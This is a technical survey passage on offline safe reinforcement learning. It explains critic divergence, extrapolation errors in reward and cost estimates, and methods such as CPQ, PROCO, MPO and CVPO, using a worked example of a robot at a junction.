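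Let $x$ be a recorded state and action, and let $x^*$ be the next state paired with the action that has the highest estimated value there. Suppose the target for $x$ is 1 above the current estimate. If $x^*$ is linked to $x$ as strongly as in the test network, an update that raises the estimate at $x$ by 0.1 also raises the value at $x^*$ by 0.45. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target rises by about 0.45, so the gap widens from 1 to 1.35, and the next update widens it further. Yue and colleagues call this *self-excitation*. If the value at $x^*$ had risen by only 0.05, the gap would have shrunk to 0.95.

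For a whole dataset, they collect the kernel values in the matrix

$$A=\gamma\,G(X^*,X)-G(X,X),$$

where $G(X,X)$ holds the links among the recorded pairs and $G(X^*,X)$ their links to the pairs used in the targets. If $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, some pattern of errors grows with every update. In one run, they used training steps 450 to 500 to predict that the values would become infinite at step 605, and the network did collapse at that point. They also found that, as values diverged, the policy's actions moved to the edge of the permitted range and stayed there.

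Their remedy is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network so that an update mostly affects nearby inputs. They tested it on nine simulated movement tasks after discarding 99% of the recorded steps at random. Without it, the values diverged in every offline method they tried, including methods designed to keep the policy near the data or the estimates low. Adding it raised the total score of conservative Q-learning, which deliberately lowers the values of unseen actions, from 50 to 300. The score of TD3+BC, which adds imitation to an off-policy algorithm, rose from 70 to 228. Normalisation made little difference on the full datasets, where these methods already did well.

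In a maze task, keeping close to the data was not always enough. With a weak constraint to follow the recorded behaviour, an existing method started well, but then its values diverged and its score fell to zero. With a strong constraint, its values stayed stable, but it never got out of the maze because the recorded behaviour was poor. The weak constraint was enough once layer normalisation was added.

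The theory behind these results has gaps. Yue and colleagues assumed very small updates and left out the slowly updated target networks that most practical algorithms use. They observed that the kernel and the policy's actions settle during training, but could not fully explain why. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* warns that this kind of analysis normally rests on assumptions that do not match common reinforcement learning practice. *AdamO* (2026) includes the learning rate in the condition for divergence. It links exploding values to a spectral radius (largest absolute eigenvalue) above 1 in the matrix that carries the error from one update to the next. On that account, the choice of optimiser can also affect whether a critic diverges.

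### A stable critic can still choose badly

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) separates selection from divergence more cleanly. It trained critics with targets that used only the actions that came next in the record, so unseen actions could not enter the targets and cause the feedback Yue and colleagues described. It then found the action with the highest estimate in each recorded state and measured its size as a fraction of the largest possible action.

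| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | The same, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand with a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The highest value estimates were almost always at the edge of the range of possible actions, and layer normalisation barely changed this. Normalisation can therefore stop values from exploding and still leave the highest estimates on actions that are missing from the data. However, the measurement shows only where the highest estimates are, not how wrong they are. A peak at the edge may be correct, because in some tasks the best action is full force in one direction.

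The paper's method combines layer normalisation with larger rewards, which push the network to distinguish more sharply between recorded and distant actions. It also trains the critic to give very low values to actions far outside the robot's physical limits, so that its estimates tend to start falling before actions reach that region.

### Unseen actions and unseen states

During training, the critic's targets can contain new actions but not new states, so all of these errors can occur in familiar states. A policy can therefore learn to cut across even if the critic has never processed a state from the far side of the junction.

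Unseen states also matter once the robot is running. After cutting across, it may reach a state that no recorded run visited, where every action is unseen and the policy's output is an extrapolation. Avoiding unseen actions helps but does not remove the danger, because a little bad luck or a new obstacle can also take the robot somewhere unfamiliar. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, point out that a learner can at least evaluate an unseen action in a recorded state, but has no reward information about an unseen state. They train several models to predict what happens next, treat disagreement among them as a sign that a state is unfamiliar, and lower the values of such states. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, focus on states that a learned model predicts are one step away from the data.

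A policy can still work in an unfamiliar state if that state resembles recorded ones in the right way. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) studied a simulated arm that reaches for a central target. They trained it with its shoulder at four angles, a quarter turn apart, and tested it at others. They gave a network value targets that were deliberately too low. When the reductions followed the symmetry of the task, the arm performed close to optimally at new angles, even with reductions ten times the highest possible return. When the reductions broke the symmetry, performance at new angles got worse as they grew. In ordinary offline learning, gaps in the data determine which values are too low, so uneven data could cause the same problem.

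### When extrapolation does no harm

Many wrong estimates have no effect. If the critic valued cutting across at 5, it would be off by 3, but a robot that takes the highest-valued action would still go fast, and the targets for earlier steps would still use the correct value of 6. The error starts to matter when the estimate rises above 6. If the policy instead gives every action some probability, any increase in the estimate can make cutting across more likely.

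Extrapolation is also safer close to the data. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for an idealised network of infinite width, that the difference between the critic's values for an unseen action and a nearby recorded action is bounded. This limits how fast the estimate can change, but the true value may change faster. For example, steering two centimetres further to the left could take the robot into a wall.

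Value estimates also tend to be more accurate for unseen actions that lie between recorded ones. On the number line used earlier, a speed halfway between slow and fast is 1.5, and the straight line gives it a value of 5, which is probably about right. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* finds that estimates are much harder to control outside the range of the recorded actions than inside it. But the estimate for an in-between action can still be wrong. If some recorded robots passed a pedestrian on the left and others on the right, a robot that took the average of the two actions would hit the pedestrian.

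Sometimes an unseen action is better than any recorded one, and extrapolation is the only way to find it offline. A critic trained on many examples of robots cutting across empty yards might correctly predict that doing so would save time in another empty yard. Methods that suppress every unseen action lose such gains. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) instead estimate the uncertainty of each Q-value to decide which ones to lower, and they warn that too much caution can also push down the values of recorded actions. The method in the paper on infeasible actions gives up unseen improvements and is meant to keep estimates outside the recorded range below the highest estimate inside it, which is 6 at the junction. If cutting across were really worth 9, the robot would lose 3 units of reward on every run.

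## What do the same errors do to the estimate of danger?

A policy that maximises reward picks out actions whose reward the critic overestimates. For cost, the harmful errors are underestimates, because the policy is trained to keep cost low. The cost critic has to extrapolate the cost of cutting across, just as the reward critic extrapolates its reward. An overestimate makes the robot avoid an action it should avoid anyway, but an underestimate makes a dangerous action look safe.

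As with reward, errors that average zero are enough to cause a bias. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the estimate $\hat Q_c$ is the true cost plus zero-mean noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \hat Q_c(s,a)\right]\le \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose two routes both have a true cost of 4, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, independently of the other. At least one estimate is too low three-quarters of the time, so the lower of the two averages 3. A robot that takes the route with the lower estimate seems to meet a cost limit of 3 on average, but its expected cost is 4 on either route. Bootstrapping then carries the low estimate into the targets for earlier states.

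Wu and colleagues measured this bias in SAC-Lag, a common off-policy algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier. At various points in training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks shown, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy kept to the cost limit poorly. The agent was learning online, so new data could correct its estimates.

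Many algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower estimate to counteract overestimation. Doing the same for cost makes underestimation of danger worse, because the lower estimate makes an action look safer. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) therefore uses the technique only for reward.

### Two errors in one number

A method with a Lagrange multiplier ranks actions by $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$. If the reward estimate is off by $e_r$ and the cost estimate by $e_c$, the combined value is off by $e_r-\lambda e_c$. When the critics overestimate reward and underestimate cost, $e_r$ is positive and $e_c$ is negative, so the two errors add up. Raising $\lambda$ should make the policy safer, but it also increases the cost error's contribution to the combined value.

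At the junction, the reward critic estimates the value of cutting across as 9 instead of 2. If the cost critic estimates its cost as 1 instead of 10, the combined value is too high by $7+9\lambda$.

| Action | Combined value | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=2/3$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | $4-\lambda$ | 4 | 3.33 | 3 | −6 |
| Go fast | $6-4\lambda$ | 6 | 3.33 | 2 | −34 |
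| Cut across, as estimated | $9-\lambda$ | 9 | 8.33 | 8 | −1 |
| Cut across, true value | $2-10\lambda$ | 2 | −4.67 | −8 | −98 |

Under the estimates, cutting across scores 5 higher than going slowly at every $\lambda$ and $3+3\lambda$ higher than going fast, so no multiplier of zero or more makes the robot reject it. Under the true values, it scores $2+9\lambda$ lower than going slowly and $4+6\lambda$ lower than going fast, so it is always the worst choice. The multiplier can change the gap between two actions only if their estimated costs differ, and here the most dangerous action has the same estimated cost as the safest.

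A smaller error in the cost estimate can cause the same problem. If the estimate were 2, going slowly would score higher at any $\lambda$ above 5. But both actions would have an estimated cost below the limit, so the algorithm would keep lowering $\lambda$ until the robot cut across every time.

A cost estimate of 4 is above the limit, so $\lambda$ would rise from zero until it hovered around $5/3$, where going slowly and cutting across score equally. The robot would then cut across in two runs out of three, with an average estimated cost of 3 but a true expected cost of 7. With the reward estimate at 9, the robot stops cutting across altogether only if the cost estimate exceeds 8.5.

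### A multiplier that moves the wrong way

The estimated cost of cutting across is 1, so the update for $\lambda$ uses $1-3=-2$ and lowers the multiplier. The true difference is $10-3=7$, which would raise it. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, the policy maximises estimated reward alone.

Overestimating cost has the opposite effect. If the critic is one unit too high for both recorded actions, their estimated costs are 2 and 5. The best mixture then appears to be going fast in one run out of three, which earns 4.67 instead of $5\tfrac{1}{3}$ and has a true expected cost of only 2. If the critic is 2.5 units too high, even going slowly seems to cost 3.5, so no mixture of the recorded actions appears to meet the limit. $\lambda$ then grows without bound, and the robot always goes slowly. In a task where it could also stand still at little or no cost, it would eventually stand still and earn nothing.

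Wu and colleagues note that, for a fixed policy, minimising over $\lambda$ drives $\lambda$ to zero if the estimated cost is below the limit and to infinity if it is above.

Their remedy estimates cost as the average of several critics plus a safety margin, which is a multiple of the critics' standard deviation. It also adds a quadratic penalty that reduces oscillation in the policy and the multiplier. As the policy settles, new data collected near it make the critics agree more, which shrinks the margin. An offline learner can add the same margin, but it collects no new data to shrink it.

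Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) report in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that offline methods with a multiplier show both kinds of failure. They describe training that oscillates or diverges, and policies so cautious that they earn almost no reward. Their method, O3SRL, restricts $\lambda$ to a short list of values. A bandit algorithm, which learns through repeated trials what option to choose, switches between those values while an ordinary offline method trains the policy. They report that two values were enough for state-of-the-art results on a standard benchmark, and that using more than five added little.

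A fixed list of values stops $\lambda$ from growing without end, but it would not help at the junction with the estimates in the table, because the robot would cut across at every value on the list. The convergence guarantee for O3SRL includes the offline learner's error as a separate term, and Chemingui and colleagues note that this error depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy.

### When violations are rare

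Costs are often zero at almost every step and large at a few, which gives the cost critic little to learn from. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) studies this problem in an online setting. Its algorithm, COX-Q, trains five cost critics, each predicting a distribution of total costs instead of an average. On tasks with a speed limit, it discards the lowest predictions to counter underestimation. On navigation tasks, where costs are sparse, discarding too many predictions can hold back learning, so COX-Q keeps them all and trains the policy on a cautious estimate that gives weight to higher-cost outcomes.

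They then compared the critics' estimates with the costs of test runs on five navigation tasks. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost, and the policies exceeded the cost limit during both data collection and testing. COX-Q's bias later approached zero, while the other off-policy methods were either too cautious or unstable.

Li and colleagues conclude that, with sparse costs, underestimation is the main bottleneck and exploration matters less, because two exploration methods gave similar results to no special exploration on these tasks. But exploration had little chance to affect the results. COX-Q's rule for resolving conflicts between reward and cost applied in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, and the algorithm keeps its exploratory steps small while the estimated cost is over the limit. The measured bias is stronger evidence for their conclusion than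 the comparison of exploration methods.

Correcting for underestimation can also make a policy too cautious. The method by Wu and colleagues made 20 updates for each new step of data, on tasks with a continuous cost signal. Li and colleagues found that this many updates quickly made the policy too cautious when costs were only 0 or 1, so they reduced the number to one. They also note that critics trained on the same data may give similar estimates for nearly unseen actions simply because they learn in similar ways, so the disagreement between them can understate the uncertainty. This limitation matters even more offline.

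A fixed record may contain no violations. If an accident happens once in a thousand runs, a record of 200 runs has an 82% chance of missing it. Every recorded cost is then zero, and a critic that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation on the data. Its estimates stay below any positive cost limit, so $\lambda$ falls to zero. Careful data collection makes such records more likely, because a supervisor who stops a robot just before it hits a wall also keeps the collision out of the data.

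The last state before the supervisor steps in has a cost of zero, even though the robot is already moving too fast to stop. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call such states safe but infeasible because they meet the constraint now but lead to a violation within a few steps, whatever the robot does. Their method, PROCO, is designed to find these states without a large set of recorded accidents.

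PROCO begins with a written description of what counts as unsafe. A large language model turns it into a cost function, with instructions to make the function stricter than the description by also flagging states close to danger. The method then checks whether the function flags every one of up to 100 unsafe examples and only a preset share of the safe data. If the function fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.

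The method also trains several networks on the recorded data to predict the next state. It then simulates short runs from recorded states, using the current policy with random noise added to the actions, and keeps only the runs that the new cost function marks as unsafe. A critic trains on these runs and the relabelled data to learn which states lead to a violation. Prediction errors accumulate over a simulated run, so the strict cost function helps because runs reach a flagged state in fewer steps.

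Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated navigation and speed-control tasks after removing all the unsafe data except the 100 examples for each task. They added PROCO to three offline methods, FISOR, CAPS and LSPC, which train a policy by weighted imitation of recorded actions. The aim was zero cost, but they counted a policy as safe if its normalised cost was at most 1. They scaled reward so that 0 is the lowest total in the data and 1 is the highest.

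| Method | Average reward, without and with PROCO | Average cost, without and with PROCO | Safe tasks out of 17, without and with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50, 0.14 | 10.70, 0.60 | 0, 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38, 0.11 | 4.96, 0.69 | 1, 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38, 0.19 | 6.99, 1.44 | 2, 8 |

The safety gains and the loss of reward are both large, although part of the lost reward came from behaviour that broke the constraint. Plain behaviour cloning was not safe on any task, with an average cost of 4.44, even though its training data contained no violations. The data did include infeasible states, so a policy could learn to approach danger from examples that did not show what followed. The averages come from three random seeds and 20 test episodes per policy.

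Removing the prediction model, the strictness of the cost function, or the checks on that function made PROCO clearly less safe. The choice of language model also mattered. PROCO's advantage became a trade-off when Xue and colleagues restored the full set of unsafe data, because adding it to FISOR then improved safety but lowered reward.

PROCO adds information that the recorded data lacks. In the junction example, an engineer could write that the strip between the lanes is dangerous, and the cost function would then flag any simulated run that entered it. But the prediction that cutting across leads into that strip would still be an extrapolation.

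### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning* (CPQ), the method by Xu and colleagues, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe without any outside description. It first trains the cost critic with an extra term:

$$\min_{Q_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\left(Q_c(s,a)-\left[c+\gamma Q_c(s',a')\right]\right)^2\right]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\nu}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right].$$

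The first part fits the recorded costs as usual. The second raises the estimated cost of actions drawn from $\nu$, a distribution of out-of-distribution actions, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. In practice the algorithm increases $\alpha$ until the estimates for those actions reach 1.5 times the cost limit, which is 4.5 at the junction.

To find such actions, CPQ first trains a *conditional variational autoencoder* on the record. This network compresses each action, given the state, into a short code and reconstructs the action from it. Training keeps the codes of recorded actions close to a standard normal distribution. CPQ then samples several actions from the current policy and treats each one as out of distribution if the KL divergence between its code and the standard normal exceeds a threshold.

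The raised costs spill over to recorded actions near the edge of the data. In early experiments, Xu and colleagues found that this distorted critic "did not work well" with a Lagrange multiplier. CPQ therefore uses the cost critic only to decide which side of the limit an action is on. Let $F(s,a)$ be the filtered value of an action, which equals $Q_r(s,a)$ if the estimated cost is at most $d$ and 0 otherwise. The reward update becomes

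$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[F(s',a')\right].$$

Future reward counts only if the next action seems safe. The policy then maximises $F$, so the same condition applies when it chooses an action.

At the junction, the filter sets the value of cutting across to 0, however high its estimated reward. It does the same for going fast, because that action's cost of 4 is over the limit. The robot therefore always goes slowly and earns 4. CPQ prevents the disaster but misses the mixture worth $5\tfrac{1}{3}$, because it applies the limit to each action separately when the limit is on the average cost. The filter also relies on Xu and colleagues' assumption that rewards are never negative. If every safe action had a negative value, a forbidden action with a value of 0 would look best.

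The tests of CPQ used three simulated robots, with torque as the cost and a limit of 30 on its discounted total. Each dataset had two million steps, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods.

The comparison included BCQ and BEAR, each with a Lagrange multiplier added. This gave BEAR one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data, and the two rose in turn until reward had little influence. A third method, combining repeated offline training with cost estimates from the recorded data, diverged on all three robots. CPQ's cost sometimes fell below the limit because the detector had mistakenly flagged familiar actions as unfamiliar. These tests provide little evidence about rare accidents, since every recorded step has a torque.

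Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ raises the estimated cost of out-of-distribution actions above the limit. The proof assumes that the behaviour policy takes those actions with some probability, however small, so it does not strictly cover an action that no robot ever took, such as cutting across. They also prove that the final policy meets the limit, but only by the critic's estimate of its cost.

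*VOCE* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an inference method that replaces the cost estimate with an upper bound. The paper argues that methods like CPQ "prematurely terminate trajectories that exceed the constraints during policy updates", and that this makes high-reward policies hard to find. Taken literally, the objection does not match the CPQ paper, which describes no step that shortens or removes recorded runs. Every entry stays in the training data, including those from the unsafe policy.

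The objection correctly describes the effect on the reward critic. When the next action fails the filter, the target shrinks to the immediate reward $r$, as if the run had ended there. But the filter depends on the expected cost from the next step onward under the current policy, and ignores the cost the recorded run has already accumulated. If a recorded robot took a dangerous turn and the current policy would take a safe one from the same state, the reward from that state onward still counts. CPQ can therefore join safe stretches of unsafe runs. Its loss at the junction supports the rest of the objection.

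Later methods also bias the cost estimate upwards. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of both unseen actions and actions known to be unsafe. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains a cost estimate for each state on recorded actions, using a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

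## How does probabilistic inference turn value estimates into a policy?

The Lagrangian methods described so far use the critics' estimates to shift the policy towards whichever action has the highest combined value. Inference methods first use the estimates to compute an improved distribution over actions, then train the policy network to match it. The two most relevant here are *maximum a posteriori policy optimisation* (MPO), which maximises reward alone, and *constrained variational policy optimization* (CVPO), which adds a cost limit. Both were developed for online learning.

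### Reasoning backwards from success

Reinforcement learning usually looks for the action that will yield the most reward. In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) instead assume that the agent did well and ask which actions it probably took. Bayes' rule answers this by combining how often the agent takes each action with how likely that action is to lead to success.

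Success therefore needs a probability. The *optimality variable* $O$ equals 1 if a run succeeded. For a trajectory $\tau$ with discounted total reward $R(\tau)$, its probability is

$$p(O=1\mid\tau)\propto\exp\left(R(\tau)/\alpha\right),$$

where the positive number $\alpha$ sets how strongly success depends on reward. No sensor records $O$. It is a mathematical device that lets high reward play the part of evidence.

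An exponential can exceed 1, which no probability may do. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that one can subtract the highest possible reward first without changing the problem. At the junction, suppose that each action always earns exactly its average reward, that $\alpha=2$, and that the current policy takes the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting 6 from each reward gives these values:

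| Action | Probability under $\pi$ | Chance of success | Product | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Go fast | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Cut across | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Two-thirds of the successful runs were fast. A robot that used the last column as its policy would earn about 5.3 on average, compared with 4.6 under $\pi$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the probability of going fast would rise to 98%, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the policy approaches the ordinary best policy.

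### The lower bound

In a task with many steps, nobody can list all the successful runs. Inference methods therefore introduce a second distribution over trajectories, the *variational distribution* $q$, and improve a lower bound on the probability of success. Let $p_\pi(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the policy. The policy's overall chance of success is the average over the runs it produces:

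$$\log p_\pi(O=1)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\left[p(O=1\mid\tau)\right].$$

Drawing the runs from $q$ instead gives the same average if one weights each run by $p_\pi(\tau)/q(\tau)$:

$$=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,p(O=1\mid\tau)\right].$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. (For the numbers 1 and 9, the logarithm of the average is 1.61 and the average logarithm is 1.10.) Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound:

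$$\ge\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\log p(O=1\mid\tau)+\log\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

The first term is $R(\tau)/\alpha$ plus a constant. The second averages to minus the KL divergence between $q$ and $p_\pi$. Dropping the constant and multiplying by $\alpha$ leaves

$$\mathcal{J}(q,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[R(\tau)\right]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(\tau)\,\|\,p_\pi(\tau)\right).$$

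So $\mathcal{J}$ is high when $q$ gives a high reward and stays close to the current policy $\pi$. At the junction, when $q$ equals $\pi$, the divergence is zero and $\mathcal{J}$ is 4.6. $\mathcal{J}$ rises to 4.97 when $q$ is the last column of the table, which is the best choice for that $\pi$. If the policy is then set equal to $q$, the divergence returns to zero and $\mathcal{J}$ rises to 5.29.

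Alternating between these two steps is called *expectation maximisation*. The *E-step* improves $q$ while the policy stays fixed, and the *M-step* fits the policy to $q$. Neither step lowers $\mathcal{J}$ if the algorithm solves it properly.

### Why q keeps the true transitions

The probability of a trajectory depends on the world as well as on the policy:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

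MPO and CVPO give $q$ the same starting states and the same transition probabilities, and let it differ only in its action probabilities $q(a\mid s)$. Everything about the world then cancels:

$$\log\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{q(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{q(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The algorithm no longer needs to know $P$, and the bound becomes a sum over steps. In the discounted form that Abdolmaleki and colleagues use, it is

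$$\mathcal{J}(q,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(r_t-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\right)\right)\right],$$

apart from an optional term for prior beliefs about the network's weights.

There is a stronger reason than convenience for keeping the transitions fixed. Successful runs tend to be lucky runs, so Bayes' rule applied to whole trajectories changes the transition probabilities too. Levine shows that, with $\alpha=1$ and no discounting, the value of an action then becomes

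$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\exp V(s')\right],$$

where $V(s')$ is the corresponding value of the next state. The best outcome dominates this expression even if it is rare. Suppose one route always earns 3, while another earns 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The second route is worth 1 on average, but the formula values it at $\log(0.1\,e^{10}+0.9)\approx 7.7$.

An agent that relied on such values would act as if it could control random outcomes. It would take the gamble and give too little weight to rare accidents, since successful runs seldom contain them. Levine calls this behaviour risk-seeking and warns that it can end disastrously. If the true transition probabilities are held fixed, the formula uses the ordinary average over next states, and the second route is worth 1 again.

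Levine's version starts from a uniform distribution over actions instead of the current policy. The KL term then becomes an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping the choice of action random. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind SAC-Lag, uses the same kind of bonus. MPO and CVPO instead measure the distance from the current policy, so each round changes the agent's behavior by a limited amount.

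### How MPO works

A round of MPO starts from the current policy $\pi_i$ and a critic for it, which trains on steps from a replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience. The E-step then solves

$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[Q_r(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_i)\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ defines a *trust region* around $\pi_i$ and replaces the penalty with weight $\alpha$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues made this change because rewards have no natural scale. If every reward were multiplied by ten, a fixed $\alpha$ would restrain $q$ only a tenth as strongly relative to reward, but a bound on the divergence would still let $q$ move just as far from $\pi_i$.

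The problem has an exact solution,

$$q(a\mid s)\propto\pi_i(a\mid s)\exp\left(Q_r(s,a)/\eta\right).$$

This is the calculation from the table, with the *temperature* $\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. The algorithm finds $\eta$ for a batch of states at once by minimising a convex function of $\eta$ alone.

Since $Q_r$ estimates returns under $\pi_i$, this $q$ is the best choice if the agent follows it for one step and then returns to $\pi_i$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore call this a partial E-step. The next round trains a new critic for the new policy and improves on that policy.

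In the M-step, the policy network $\pi_\theta$ learns to imitate $q$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

This resembles behaviour cloning, but the examples come from the policy itself and are weighted according to the critic's values. The second KL limit keeps the network from fitting one batch of samples too closely. MPO only compares the critic's values for several actions in the same state, whereas methods such as DDPG follow the critic's gradient towards better actions.

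Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO with agents that collected new data throughout training. On 18 simulated control tasks, MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average to reach its best performance. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, it matched PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, after about 70,000 trajectories, whereas PPO needed about a million.

*V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019), an on-policy version of MPO, gives weight only to actions from the latest trajectories, and only to the half that turned out best relative to the value of the state. MPO instead samples new actions from its policy in each stored state and uses the critic to score them, even if no agent has tried them there.

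### CVPO adds the cost limit

The distribution in the first table has an expected cost of about 3.2, which breaks the limit of 3, and nothing in MPO would prevent that. Liu and colleagues, in the paper that introduced CVPO, restrict $q$ to distributions whose expected cost is within the limit. The E-step becomes

$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[Q_r(s,a)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]\le d,\qquad\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_i)\right]\le\varepsilon_E.$$

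Reward and cost are linear in $q$ and the KL divergence is convex, so the problem has no false optima in which a solver could get stuck. To solve it, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the cost limit, $\eta$ to the trust region and $\kappa$ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $q(a\mid s)$ to zero gives

$$Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)-\eta\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a\mid s)}-\eta-\kappa=0.$$

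The last two terms are the same for every action in a state, so they end up in a normalising constant $Z(s)$, and

$$q(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right).$$

Lagrangian methods maximise the same combined value, $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$, where $\lambda$ again sets how heavily cost counts against reward. CVPO uses this value to reweight the current policy $\pi_i$, which gives $q$. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the actions with the highest combined value, while a high one leaves $q$ close to $\pi_i$. If $\pi_i$ gives an action zero probability, so does $q$, but the Gaussian policies common in robotics never give exactly zero.

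Here is one E-step at the junction with exact critics. The policy is the same as before, with $\eta=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$ fixed by hand.

| Action | $\pi$ | $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ | $\exp\left((Q_r-\lambda Q_c)/\eta\right)$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 0.49 |
| Go fast | 0.4 | 4 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
| Cut across | 0.1 | −3 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

With correct values, a single E-step reduces the probability of cutting across from one in ten to about one in 260. The expected reward rises from 4.6 to about 5.0, and the expected cost falls from 3.1, just over the limit, to about 2.5.

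The formula doesn't account for how much evidence supports a Q-value, so a pure guess has the same effect as an equal estimate based on a thousand runs. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system, and criticises the framing in Levine's tutorial for what it calls a clear and simple shortcoming. The word "inference" can mislead here because in MPO and CVPO it refers to inferring which actions are associated with success, and the E-step treats the Q-values as known.

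### Finding the temperature and the price

CVPO does not set $\eta$ and $\lambda$ by hand. It finds them by minimising the *dual function*

$$g(\eta,\lambda)=\lambda d+\eta\,\varepsilon_E+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i}\exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\right].$$

The dual function's slope in $\lambda$ is the limit $d$ minus the expected cost of $q$, so minimising the function raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ when the expected cost exceeds $d$ and lowers it when the cost is below $d$. The slope in $\eta$ is $\varepsilon_E$ minus the divergence of $q$ from $\pi_i$, so the temperature $\eta$ rises when the divergence exceeds the trust-region limit $\varepsilon_E$.

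With $\varepsilon_E=0.1$ at the junction, the minimum is at $\eta\approx 2.5$ and $\lambda\approx 0.10$. The resulting $q$ is about (0.38, 0.60, 0.02), with an expected reward of 5.1 and an expected cost of exactly 3. The distribution from the hand-set values is about as far from $\pi$, but its higher cost penalty keeps its expected cost about half a unit below the limit. If $\varepsilon_E$ were about 0.21, the trust region would be just wide enough to include the best policy overall, which goes fast in two runs out of three.

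Liu and colleagues prove that $g$ is convex and show that its minimum is unique unless one of the Q-values is the same for every action or the two are proportional. They use one $\eta$ and one $\lambda$ for each batch of states. A separate pair for every state would take much more computation and be more sensitive to errors in the Q-values. With a shared pair, however, the limit applies to the average over the batch, so low expected costs in some states can offset a high one in another.

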